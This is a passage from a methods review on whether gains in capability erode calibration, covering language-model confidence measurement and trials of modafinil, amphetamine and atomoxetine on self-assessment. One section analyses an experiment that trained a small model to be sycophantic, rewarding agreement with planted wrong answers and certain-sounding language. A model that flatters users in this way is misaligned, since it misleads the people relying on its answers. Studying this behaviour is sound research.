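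Over the whole test, over-confidence falls from about 7 points to 1. But at matched accuracy, confidence is the same before and after the boost in capability. It is 75% where accuracy is 70%, and 85% where accuracy is 85%. Over-confidence falls because the subject no longer finds any question as hard as the hard ones were before.

The right comparison depends on the question. An operator who wants to know how often a model will mislead users on a fixed workload should care about the fall from 7 points to 1, but a researcher testing whether the intervention changed self-knowledge needs the matched comparison.

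Matching can itself mislead if a researcher uses the same answers to select questions and to measure over-confidence. Among questions on which the improved model scored 70%, some will have been selected only because the model was lucky or unlucky on them, so the 70% is partly chance. A safer method is to ask the model each question several times, sort the questions using half of the attempts, and analyse the other half. People remember the questions, so for them the sorting can rely on how well other people did. A model's own ratings of difficulty are a poor substitute, given what *Wrong and More Confident* found.

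### Expectation

People who take a drug they believe will sharpen their minds may rate their performance higher because of that belief alone. Winkler and Hermann tested this with a nasal spray of sesame oil and a trace of capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. They told 25 participants that it was modafinil and would improve their performance, told another 25 that it was an allergy medicine that would dampen their nervous system, and gave the remaining 25 no spray. Everyone then repeated the attention tests and rated how their performance compared with the first time.

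The "modafinil" group rated their change in performance 1.16 standard deviations more favourably than the "allergy medicine" group did, but the groups' actual change in performance did not differ on any of the tests. Winkler and Hermann had enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting even a small effect, so the null result is some evidence against one. Part of the gap in ratings may come from the "allergy medicine" group marking themselves down. A rating of change is also not a probability, so it can't show how far anyone's confidence exceeded their accuracy. Still, in a trial without a placebo, a drug that does nothing could easily appear to raise confidence without raising accuracy, as in claim (a).

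Expectation doesn't always have this effect. In one earlier study that Winkler and Hermann review, people who expected the stimulant methylphenidate felt more aroused but neither rated themselves higher nor did better. In another, students who expected caffeine had better attention whether or not their coffee contained any. A fair comparison therefore needs a placebo group even to measure the change in capability.

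In a blinded trial, participants don't know whether they have the drug or a placebo, and in a double-blind trial the people testing them don't know either. Stimulants can undermine this, because a racing heart is a strong hint that a participant took the drug. Trials can use an active placebo, which produces some sensation, as the capsaicin did in the nasal spray. They should also ask participants at the end which treatment they think they received. If most people guess correctly, the drug and placebo groups had different expectations.

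A balanced-placebo design goes further and varies the drug and the expectation separately.

| | Told it is the drug | Told it is a placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receives the drug | Drug and expectation | Drug only |
| Receives a placebo | Expectation only | Neither |

Comparing the two rows gives the effect of the drug, and comparing the two columns gives the effect of believing one has taken it. The four cells also show whether the drug works differently on people who expect it, which an ordinary blinded trial can't show because everyone in it is equally unsure whether they took the drug. One trial of Adderall's ingredients used this design. Its weakness is that researchers must lie to half the participants, and those who feel the stimulant working may stop believing they took a placebo.

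The wording of a prompt can change a language model's stated confidence. When Xu and colleagues asked models to answer in the role of an expert or a layperson, stated confidence rose for the expert and fell for the layperson, with little change in accuracy. A developer who adds "you are an expert assistant" to the new version's prompt but not the old one's has changed both the model and the prompt, so a rise in stated confidence may come from the prompt.

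### One way of asking, one scale

Confidence can also change because the researcher measured it differently. Xu and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence on 100 difficult factual questions in two ways. When the model answered each question and stated its confidence at the same time, its average confidence was 87% and its accuracy was 31%. When it estimated how many questions in a group of ten it could answer, without answering them, its average confidence was 25%, and its accuracy when asked separately to answer them was 36%. But on easy college biology questions, the second method raised the ECE of Llama-3-70B from 1 point to 17. It also yields only an estimated score out of ten, which doesn't indicate which answers are right.

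Much smaller changes can also affect a model's confidence. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, asked OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano to choose between Alzheimer-type disease and depression for invented patients. Giving the two options by name instead of by letter lowered its stated confidence by about 3 points. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it presents the same answer as the user's.

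Token confidence has a different weakness, which affects any comparison between a model that reasons in writing and one that doesn't. If the written reasoning ends with "therefore the answer is C", the next token is almost certain to be C, even if the reasoning was doubtful. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token confidence with stated confidence, but found that their step-by-step prompts biased the token probabilities in this way. A rise in token confidence after reasoning training may therefore reflect only where in the text the researcher measured the probability.

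A comparison of stated confidence needs to account for how models use the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 and found that each used between 15 and 28 different values. Each model's three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common value was 95, and it was right on 85% of the questions where it gave that number. People also round, but with so few values, a small change in habit can look like a change in self-knowledge. If training moved a model's most common value from 95 to 100, its average confidence could rise by several points without any change in how well its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

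Changing the range doesn't spread the answers out. When Dai and Wang set the bottom of the scale at 60, with 60 meaning no confidence at all, the models still answered near the top. A "95" on that scale converts to a confidence of only 87.5%, because it is 35 points up a 40-point range. On a scale from 3 to 38, one model gave numbers clearly outside the range in 21% of its answers.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which gave every model a higher M-ratio than the usual scale. But they calculated M-ratio by treating right and wrong answers as the two stimuli, a method that Cacioli tried and withdrew, so the advantage is doubtful. The evidence about round numbers doesn't depend on that calculation. Whatever the scale, a before-and-after study should use the same one both times and publish how often each value occurred.

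### Checking the marking

Every measure of self-knowledge depends on answers being marked correctly. Cacioli's comparison of four language models shows what can happen when they aren't.

The study used 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions that people had typed into a search engine. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered each question at seven temperatures (a setting for how randomly a model picks its words), for a total of 224,000 answers. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. A program marked an answer right if it matched an accepted answer exactly or if the two were at least 85% similar in spelling.

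In the second version of the paper, the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. Mistral had the lowest accuracy on the trivia questions, at 43%, and the highest normalised metacognitive information, at 0.328. Gemma 2 had the highest accuracy, at 60%, and the lowest information, at 0.143. The other two models fell in between, also in reverse order, and the search questions gave the same ordering. Cacioli was cautious about the result and suggested that better models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any confidence signal to detect. The result would still have appealed to anyone looking for a trade-off between capability and self-knowledge.

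The third version withdrew it because the marking program had penalised long answers. If the accepted answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the two strings are only about 36% similar, so the program marks the answer wrong. This happened most to the wordiest model. Cacioli changed the program to accept any response that contains the right answer, then recalculated everything. Mistral's information scores fell by 37% to 48% in the four subject areas that both versions report, while the other models' scores changed much less. The rank correlation between accuracy and information went from −1 on both sets of questions to −0.8 on the trivia questions and zero on the search questions. With four models, a random ordering would give −0.8 or lower one time in six.

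Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the effect of marking errors on AUROC2 depends on whether the errors are related to confidence. If they are unrelated, AUROC2 moves towards 0.5 and no method of measuring confidence gains an unfair advantage. If something like length affects both the marking and the confidence, AUROC2 can move in either direction, which can explain why bad marking made confidence look more informative.

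Suppose, for example, that a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones are long, and it has low confidence in every long answer and high confidence in every short one. Its confidence carries no information about correctness, so AUROC2 is 0.5. A grading program then marks 15 of the 30 long right answers as wrong. Measured accuracy drops to 45%, and because those 15 answers all had low confidence, measured AUROC2 rises to 0.65. The model now seems less capable than it is, and better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which is the pattern that Cacioli first reported.

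Santilli and colleagues found the same problem in common practice. They marked four models' answers with seven automatic methods and compared eight ways of measuring uncertainty. When marking was based on shared words, answer length was competitive with serious measures of uncertainty. When another language model did the marking, length came last. The model judges' marks also matched human marks most closely on a sample of 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues recommend using model judges, but only after checking them against human marking on the task at hand. They also warn against using the same model as both the judge and the source of the confidence.

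The usual safeguards did not catch Cacioli's error. Cacioli had registered the analysis of three of the models in advance, the sample was very large, and the result replicated on a second set of questions. But the same program marked both sets, so the error recurred. The paper's first version, which used M-ratio, had reported the opposite difference between models. The same data have now supported three different accounts of which models' confidence best tracks whether their answers are right.

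The latest account isn't final either. People who did not know which model had written each response checked another 630 responses and found that 18.4% of the answers the corrected program still rejected were right. That rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4. Two findings have held so far. Gemma 2 scores low on both sets of questions, and some models' confidence is much more informative than others'.

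A study of training should have people grade a sample of answers from both versions of the model without knowing which version wrote each one. Otherwise, a change in answer length caused by training could look like a change in self-knowledge.

Answers that can't be scored need the same care. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic questions, and they dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe". This treats all the models alike, but if an intervention made a model hedge more often, dropping the hedged answers would discard the best evidence that it had become less confident. Researchers should at least report how many answers they dropped in each condition.

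### Enough data

If a model is right 70% of the time, its score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The difference between scores on two independent samples of this size has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way. Over-confidence is about as noisy, because most of the noise comes from which answers happen to be right. Detecting smaller differences takes many more questions, about 16,000 in each sample for a margin of 1 point.

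Asking both versions the same questions gives a much more precise estimate of the difference in accuracy, since the versions will mostly succeed and fail on the same ones. If exactly one version is right on 100 of the 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 percentage points.

Sahoo's sycophancy experiment shows how easily a difference within the noise can be mistaken for a finding. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for language that sounded certain. Sahoo then measured the model's token confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in five subjects.

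| | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
| Trained on quiz answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
| Trained to be sycophantic | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

The sycophantic model's ECE was 0.006 higher than the original model's. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.41 for this difference, but the results section gives 0.38 and reports 0.41 for the comparison with the quiz-trained copy. With either value, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about four times in ten if the training had no effect. Each interval extends roughly 0.025 on either side of the estimate, about four times the difference.

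Sahoo acknowledges that the result isn't significant but also describes it as "consistent directional calibration degradation", and the paper's title refers to collapse. The data don't support that reading, but they also don't show that sycophancy training is harmless. If the two samples are treated as independent, the true change in ECE could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.03 to a rise of 0.04. The range is probably somewhat narrower because both versions answered the same questions.

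The training may also have been too weak to test the idea. Before training, the model already corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, which Sahoo attributes to earlier instruction tuning. There was only one training run of each kind, and adding more questions wouldn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

Sahoo also recalibrated all three models with a correction fitted to 200 of the questions. On the other 800, the ECE was 0.037 for the quiz-trained model, 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.060 for the original model. Sahoo takes the gap between the first two as a sign of damage that recalibration could not repair, but the original model had the highest error without any sycophancy training.

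The reliability of an AUROC2 estimate depends more on the number of mistakes than on the number of questions. Nazzal compared five OpenAI models on 108 scored trials each. GPT-5 had the highest AUROC2, at 0.919, and GPT-4.1 mini had 0.786, but their accuracies imply that they made only six and four mistakes, respectively. Each of GPT-5's mistakes therefore determines a sixth of its score. The trials also weren't independent, since they came from 36 invented patients, each presented in three formats. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, so its AUROC2 is undefined.

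Any successful intervention makes this problem worse, because it leaves fewer mistakes to analyse. A researcher who wants 100 mistakes needs about 330 questions if accuracy is 70%, but 2,000 questions or a harder test if it is 95%.

### Different products are not before and after

Comparing current models does not show whether a gain in capability reduces a model's self-knowledge, because they are separate products and may differ in size, training data and training method. In Nazzal's results, GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1 nano, at 96% against 94%, but had the lower AUROC2, at 0.786 against 0.873. The models made so few mistakes that the difference in AUROC2 may also be due to chance.

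Comparing how often models guess can be just as misleading. Suppose the guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either answers wrongly or declines to answer. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses on 60% of the other 10 gives six wrong answers. So does a model that gets 40 right and guesses on 10% of the other 60.

The rate doesn't measure calibration either, because it involves no probabilities. A model can lower it by declining to answer more often, even if some of the answers it withholds would have been right. How readily a model declines depends partly on what its developer rewarded. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the argument that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

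Comparisons that favour the more capable models need the same caution. Of the six models Dai and Wang tested, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate and had the lowest ECE, while Qwen3-30B was the least accurate and had the highest. The hard-easy effect alone would tend to produce that pattern.

On Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test, the reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. But the chat group included Claude Haiku 3 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while the reasoning models were larger and mostly newer. Reasoning training may well have improved calibration, but so may size, age or any other difference between the groups.

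Developers could answer the question directly by publishing calibration before and after each stage of training, as OpenAI partly did for GPT-4. None of the nine recent reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked includes a calibration figure, even for the finished model, although the two reviewers say they may have missed isolated exceptions elsewhere. Outsiders can make the comparison for Olmo 3, one of the nine, but only the developers can make it for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

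## Modafinil and amphetamine

Modafinil treats narcolepsy and also keeps healthy people awake. During the 1991 Gulf War, French military doctors could prescribe it to pilots and mechanics who were short of sleep, and several air forces now allow it on missions that can't wait for the crew to rest. Pilots who don't realize how tired they are may fly when they should decline, so the claim that modafinil makes people over-confident matters outside the laboratory, although it is based on a few small trials.

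Amphetamine (including Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts) and methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) are treatments for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Many students without ADHD take them to study. The gain in capability from these drugs is often doubtful, so they are a poor test of whether such gains reduce self-knowledge.

### Over-confidence during 64 hours awake

In a double-blind trial, Baranski and Pigeau kept volunteers awake and working for 64 hours and gave them either 300 mg of modafinil, 20 mg of d-amphetamine or a placebo. The tasks were a visual judgement and complex mental addition. The placebo group's performance fell markedly as the volunteers lost sleep, but they still assessed it accurately. The amphetamine group also assessed its performance accurately throughout. The modafinil group reliably overestimated its performance, especially two to four hours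 after a dose.

The hard-easy effect can't explain this, because modafinil counteracts much of the damage that sleep loss does to performance, which by itself should have reduced over-confidence. The timing also suggests that the drug was responsible. *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2025) reports that modafinil's concentration in the blood peaks two to four hours after absorption. Since the group did better than it would have without the drug and still overrated itself, this is an example of claim (b), that accuracy and confidence both rise but confidence rises more.

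The amphetamine group is evidence against a general trade-off between capability and calibration. Van Cutsem and colleagues report that earlier research found similar effects of modafinil and d-amphetamine on vigilance. If better vigilance normally came with over-confidence, the amphetamine group should have been over-confident too.

Both results probably come from very few people. *Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work* (1995) appears to describe the same trial. It tested the same three treatments on 41 military volunteers over the same 64 hours, which would mean about 14 people in each group. A single comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological effect. The trial could therefore have missed moderate over-confidence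 in the amphetamine group, and the size of the modafinil effect is very uncertain.

### Rested volunteers and tired drivers

Most healthy people who take modafinil are not sleep-deprived, so the same laboratory repeated the test with rested volunteers. Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance*, gave 18 adults a placebo on one occasion and about 300 mg of modafinil on another. The volunteers did a set of cognitive tests before each dose, then again 90 and 180 minutes after it. They rated their confidence in each answer on two of the tasks and estimated their overall performance on four.

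Modafinil improved reaction time and vigilance, and people felt less tired and more motivated. Their confidence in individual answers was well calibrated with and without the drug. Their estimates of their performance on whole tasks leaned towards over-confidence on modafinil, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 18 people, a trial of this design has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

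People may arrive at the two kinds of rating differently. *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements* (Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that ratings of a whole test depend more on people's beliefs about themselves, and tend to be more over-confident, than ratings of single answers. A drug that makes people feel capable could therefore raise their ratings of the whole test without affecting their ratings of single answers. The 2004 results are equally consistent with this idea and with no effect at all.

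Later authors have overstated this trial's result. Van Cutsem and colleagues list it among studies that "demonstrated" that modafinil causes over-confidence, although elsewhere in the same article they call the result a trend.

They also list a driving study by Gurtman, Broadbear and Redman (2008), *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving*, in which 16 people stayed awake overnight on two occasions. The participants took 300 mg of modafinil on one night and a placebo on the other, at 2:30 or 3:30 in the morning, and drove a simulator two hours later. Modafinil helped them keep to their lane, but it helped less with controlling their speed, staying on the road and reacting quickly on a second task.

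The participants also rated their driving more favourably on modafinil. Gurtman and colleagues say only that the drug "may have" made them over-confident on short trips. Drivers who judged themselves accurately would also give better ratings if they were driving better, and there is no obvious way to convert a rating into centimetres of lane position. Because the results were mixed, a large reported improvement would be accurate from a driver who thought mainly about staying in lane, but not from one who thought about speed. The trial was only single-blind, so the experimenters may have known who had taken the drug.

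Two other results count against the claim. In a trial of only five men, who stayed awake for 40 hours in a hot room, self-assessments were accurate both on placebo and on a lower dose of modafinil (100 mg three times a day). Van Cutsem and colleagues also cite a 2020 brain-imaging study by Li and colleagues in which modafinil did not change confidence.

### The student pilots

Van Cutsem and colleagues tested 11 military student pilots, who each stayed awake at home on two separate nights. On one night they took 200 mg of modafinil at 8 p.m. and another 200 mg eight hours later. On the other they took calcium tablets. They did a 10-minute vigilance test ten times between the first morning and the following afternoon, pressing the space bar whenever a stimulus appeared. Before each test they marked how they expected to do, on a line from "poorly" to "extremely well". Afterwards they marked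 how they thought they had done.

The pilots performed better on modafinil. At 4 a.m. their average reaction time was 333 milliseconds on modafinil and 383 on placebo, and they averaged 3 lapses (reactions slower than half a second) instead of 12. On placebo, their ratings of their own performance correlated with their reaction times, at −0.35 before the test and −0.47 after it (negative because a shorter reaction time is better). On modafinil, neither correlation was significant. Van Cutsem and colleagues conclude that the pilots judged themselves less accurately on modafinil and overestimated their performance.

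The lack of a correlation doesn't show that the pilots overestimated themselves. Adding 20 points to every pilot's ratings would have left the correlation unchanged, and a correlation can also be absent in people who underrate themselves. A mark on a line also can't be compared with a time in milliseconds, so the study didn't measure over-confidence.

A loss of accuracy would still matter, but Van Cutsem and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation. Modafinil prevented most of the slowing, so reaction times varied much less, and performances are harder to rank when they are nearly the same.

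The size of this effect can be estimated. Assume that the drug does nothing to self-assessment, so that a given slowing lowers the rating by as much as it does on placebo, and the ratings scatter as widely around that trend. If r is the correlation on placebo and k is the spread of reaction times on modafinil divided by their spread on placebo, the expected correlation on modafinil is:

expected r = k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

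Combining the published averages and standard deviations for the ten tests gives a spread of about 36 milliseconds on modafinil and 60 on placebo, so k is about 0.6. Applying the formula changes −0.35 to −0.22 and −0.47 to −0.31. The correlations should therefore have become considerably weaker even if the pilots knew themselves as well as before.

They should not have disappeared, but a real correlation of −0.22 can easily fail to reach significance. Eleven pilots tested ten times each provide 110 pairs of ratings and reaction times in each condition. A correlation of −0.35 could have the reported p-value of less than 0.001 only if the analysis treated most of those pairs as independent. They aren't, because a pilot who is usually fast and usually rates himself highly contributes ten similar pairs.

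With 110 independent pairs, a significance test would miss a true correlation of −0.22 about one time in three, and one of −0.31 about one time in ten. If the 110 pairs held only as much information as 30 independent ones, it would miss them nearly 80% and just over 60% of the time, respectively. In that case the placebo correlation of −0.35 wouldn't be significant either.

Pooling the tests also makes the correlation hard to interpret. It could arise only because faster pilots rate themselves higher than slower pilots, even if none of them notices when his own reactions slow down. A pilot deciding whether to fly at 4 a.m. needs to notice that change. Analyzing each pilot's changes across tests separately would have been more informative.

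Van Cutsem and colleagues also did not test whether the correlations on modafinil and placebo differ from each other. Finding a significant correlation in only one condition doesn't show that the two differ. For example, with 110 independent pairs, a correlation of −0.15 would not be significant, but neither would the difference between −0.15 and −0.35. For the ratings made after the test, the difference between −0.15 and −0.47 would be significant. But −0.31 is the fairer benchmark because it allows for the narrower range of reaction times, and −0.15 does not differ significantly from it.

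The pilots rated their performance higher on modafinil after each test (p = 0.018), but they had also performed better, so at least part of the increase was justified. They said they would be unsafe to fly on 7% of occasions on modafinil and 15% on placebo, a difference that just missed significance. Van Cutsem and colleagues find this worrying given the missing correlations. But the tests involved no flying, and people who react faster and lapse less often may well be safer.

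Expectation may have contributed too. The researchers told the pilots that the placebo was slow-release caffeine so that they would expect it to have some effect, but all 11 worked out on which night they had taken modafinil. The results therefore fit a loss of self-knowledge about as well as they fit no loss.

### What sleep loss does on its own

Excluding the imaging study, all but one of the modafinil trials that measured self-assessment compared the drug with a placebo in tired people. If lost sleep itself distorted self-assessment, a drug that restores alertness might improve it.

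Sundelin and colleagues ran a much larger study of sleep loss that involved no drug. They randomly assigned 182 healthy people to a night without sleep or a normal night, then gave them five short tests on a phone three times the next day. The tests covered attention, mental arithmetic, two kinds of memory, and naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour. After each test, participants rated their performance from 1 to 9.

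The tired participants tended to do worse and rated themselves lower. Fifty-one percent of their ratings were at or above the overall median, compared with 68% in the rested group. So as a group, they had some idea they were impaired.

Individuals were much less accurate. Sundelin and colleagues counted a rating as correct if a person's score and self-rating were both below the median or both at or above it. By that standard, 55% of the tired group's ratings and 59% of the rested group's were correct, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The researchers estimated a less than 1% chance that sleep loss reduces accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, but they could not rule out a loss of 5 points.

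This is less reassuring than it seems, because the rested group was already so close to guessing that the tired group had little accuracy to lose. The measure also depends on people knowing how they compare with others, but they may have been comparing themselves with their usual performance. Someone who normally adds up 28 pairs of numbers in two minutes and manages 22 after a bad night could reasonably rate herself low and still be above the median, which was somewhere between 16 and 20.

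Sundelin and colleagues describe smaller studies that found over-confidence after sleep loss, others that found under-confidence or better accuracy, and others that found no effect. They suggest that small samples and differences in tasks and measures explain much of the disagreement. In one study, nurses on night shifts became more pessimistic about their reaction times although their performance was hardly impaired.

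A possible reason is that people judge their performance partly by how much effort it took. Tests feel harder after a night awake, so people rate themselves lower, whether or not they did worse. A stimulant such as modafinil could make tired people over-confident if it removed the feeling of effort more completely than it restored performance. Their ability to monitor themselves would be unchanged, but the drug would have made effort a misleading cue.

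The evidence for this explanation is mixed. At noon and 4 p.m. on the second day, the student pilots felt sleepier after modafinil than after placebo, perhaps because the drug was wearing off, though they still reacted faster at 4 p.m. If sleepiness had determined their ratings, those ratings should have been lower on modafinil at those times. But the pilots' ratings after the tests were higher on modafinil overall, and the difference did not change significantly over time. Amphetamine also counts against the explanation, because it too makes people feel alert, yet Baranski and Pigeau's amphetamine group was not over-confident.

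### Amphetamine without a measurable gain

Other amphetamine research did find inflated self-ratings. *Objective and subjective cognitive enhancing effects of mixed amphetamine salts* (Ilieva, Boland and Farah, 2012) describes a placebo-controlled trial from 1964 in which Smith and Beecher gave people a calculus test. Everyone overestimated their performance, but the amphetamine group did so by significantly more. Davis, who had worked with British soldiers in the Second World War, wrote in 1947 that people who had taken amphetamine usually judged its effects more favourably than the experimenter did.

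Ilieva, Boland and Farah tested both performance and belief in 46 participants, aged 21 to 30, who had never used stimulants. To reduce practice effects, participants first completed a full round of tests without a capsule. Each then took 20 mg of mixed amphetamine salts in one pair of sessions and a placebo in another. The 13 measures included memory for words and faces, creativity, abstract reasoning, and mathematics and reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

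On average, the drug did not improve any of the 13 measures. Participants solved 8.1 of 12 reasoning problems on the drug and 8.2 on placebo, and answered 13.1 of 27 mathematics questions on the drug and 13.8 on placebo. The trial had a 95% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation on any one measure, so large benefits are unlikely but small ones are still possible.

After the cognitive tests, participants rated how the capsule had affected their performance, from 1 ("impaired my performance extremely") to 100 ("improved my performance extremely"), with 50 meaning no effect. They rated the drug higher than the placebo.

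The study shows that amphetamine can make people overrate the drug, which is different from making them over-confident in their answers. The result resembles claim (a), in which confidence rises and accuracy does not, but participants were judging what the capsule had done, not how many answers they got right. Someone can wrongly think that a pill raised her score from 10 right answers to 13 and still know that she got 13. Her mistake is about what she would have scored without the pill. People who could feel the drug working may also have assumed that it must have helped.

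The average may also hide real benefits for some people. On the drug, participants who had scored below the median before taking any capsule remembered more words and were better at finding shapes hidden in a larger design, while those above the median tended to do slightly worse. With 13 independent measures, chance alone would produce two or more such significant results about one time in seven. The hidden-shapes result is more credible because it repeats a finding from the same group's earlier research. If it is real, some participants who thought the drug had helped them were right.

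A smaller trial, *Neurocognitive, Autonomic, and Mood Effects of Adderall* (Weyandt, White and colleagues, 2018), did not find the same belief. Thirteen students took 30 mg of Adderall and answered the same question. Their average rating was 47.5 on the drug and 44.4 on placebo. The difference was not significant, and both averages were on the "impaired" side of the scale. The ratings were twice as spread out on the drug, so the students seem to have disagreed about its effect. Their performance on the drug was also mixed, with steadier reaction times but slightly fewer digits remembered.

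Thirteen people are too few to contradict Ilieva and colleagues' result. Weyandt and colleagues suggest that a placebo effect probably explains the belief in the earlier trial. An ordinary placebo effect can't explain it, because participants in that trial rated the drug higher than the placebo. A placebo effect could explain the difference only if participants had recognised the drug by how it felt and this had shaped their expectations.

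The students in Weyandt and colleagues' trial could probably feel the Adderall, which had large effects on heart rate, positive emotion and how strongly they felt a drug effect, but only small or moderate effects on the tests. Methylphenidate may be similar. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* (2016), Batistela, Bueno and colleagues gave 36 young people a placebo or 10, 20 or 40 mg. They found no difference on tests of attention and memory, but those on the highest dose reported greater wellbeing than those on placebo.

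Students who use these drugs notice that work feels different. For *Enhancement stimulants* (2013), Ilieva and Farah asked 40 students without ADHD who had used stimulants to rate the effects from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning no effect. The students rated attention 6.3, energy, alertness and motivation about 6.2 each, self-confidence 5.1 and intelligence 5.0. They were recalling past experience with no placebo for comparison, and people who found the drugs useless may have been less likely to keep taking them. Still, if a drug mainly makes work more enjoyable, a student can easily overestimate how productive they were.

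Modafinil and methylphenidate don't reliably improve the performance of rested people either. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, tested 16 men on each drug. After the researchers corrected for the large number of tests, 200 mg of modafinil had no significant effect on anything they measured. Methylphenidate improved one memory score. A day after learning a list of 72 words, the men recalled 21 on the drug and 14 on placebo. A study of self-knowledge needs a gain like this, but the researchers didn't ask the men how confident they were in the words they recalled.

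### Harder work on the knapsack problem

Another stimulant trial, *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023), examined the quality of 40 people's work on knapsack problems. Each problem offers 10 or 12 items with different weights and values, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. The best set is hard to find because there are so many possible combinations, and participants didn't learn whether they had found it. Each person took one treatment per session over four double-blind sessions: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine (another name for d-amphetamine), 200 mg of modafinil and a placebo.

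People found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. The average value they packed was slightly lower on the drugs, though they worked harder. On methylphenidate they spent 29 seconds longer on a problem and moved items in or out of the knapsack six more times. Dextroamphetamine added 19 seconds and seven moves. The increases on modafinil were smaller and not significant.

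Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of effort as the average gain in value per move, which fell on all three drugs. Part of that fall is arithmetic, because people who make more moves but end up with about the same value gain less per move. On a drug, people's first full knapsack also had fewer items in common with the best solution. This result doesn't have the same arithmetic problem, and it suggests that their search was less systematic from the start. People who were more productive than average on placebo tended to be less productive than average on each of the drugs.

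None of this is evidence about over-confidence, because the procedure that Bowman and colleagues describe includes no confidence rating and no question about how well participants thought they had done. Participants who worked harder for a slightly worse result could have known that they were struggling, and the extra time they took could reflect doubt as easily as motivation. The researchers could have found out by asking participants, after each problem, for the probability that their solution was the best one.

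### Which claims the trials support

| Study | Drug and people who took it | Gain in performance | Claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baranski and Pigeau | Modafinil, probably about 14 | Yes, compared with tired people on placebo | (b) |
| Baranski and Pigeau | d-amphetamine, probably about 14 | Probably, if as effective as modafinil | None; evidence against (b) |
| Baranski and colleagues | Modafinil, 18 | Yes, in reaction time and vigilance | None for single answers; a weak hint of (b) for whole tasks |
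| Gurtman and colleagues | Modafinil, 16 | Yes, mainly in lane-keeping | Possibly (b) |
| Van Cutsem and colleagues | Modafinil, 11 | Yes, in reaction time and lapses | None; no measure of over-confidence |
| Ilieva and colleagues | Mixed amphetamine salts, 46 | None on average | Resembles (a), but about the drug's effect |
| Weyandt and colleagues | Mixed amphetamine salts, 13 | Mixed | None |
| Bowman and colleagues | All three stimulants, 40 | None | None; confidence not measured |

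Studies of these drugs have barely tested claim (c), that accuracy rises while the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones does not. Baranski and colleagues collected confidence in individual answers on two tasks in 2004, but the result they emphasise is about calibration. The student pilots' correlations come closest to measuring sensitivity, but they compare whole tests and depend heavily on how much performance varied.

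The four modafinil studies in the table that measured self-assessment and the trial of five men together gave the drug to about 64 people. Only one of these five studies found reliable over-confidence, in a group of probably about 14 people during 64 hours without sleep. Only one tested rested people, who make up most of the drug's healthy users, and it found them well calibrated on single answers.

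## Drugs that alter noradrenaline

In the stimulant trials, people mostly rated their performance on a whole test, and a single rating can't show whether someone knows which of her answers were wrong. In experiments on noradrenaline, a chemical that the brain and body release during alertness and stress, people have rated their confidence on every trial of a simple task, a hundred or more times each. These experiments separately measure accuracy and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so they can test claim (c), that only accuracy rises.

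### Atomoxetine

Atomoxetine, a non-stimulant ADHD drug, slows the reabsorption of noradrenaline by the nerve cells that release it. This leaves more noradrenaline, and in some brain regions more dopamine, to act on other cells. In a double-blind study, Nuiten and colleagues gave 27 healthy men 40 mg of atomoxetine in one session and a placebo in another, in varying order. In a third session the men took donepezil, which raises a different brain chemical and had no reliable effect on their judgements.

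The men judged which way faint striped patches tilted and reported high or low confidence with the same button press. Before the drug sessions, the researchers set the faintness for each man so that he was right about 75% of the time. They then kept it fixed, so any gain in ability would appear as better performance.

| Measure | On atomoxetine, compared with placebo | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
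| d' (telling the tilts apart) | Higher | p = 0.02, one-sided |
| meta-d' (telling right answers from wrong ones) | No significant change | p = 0.41 |
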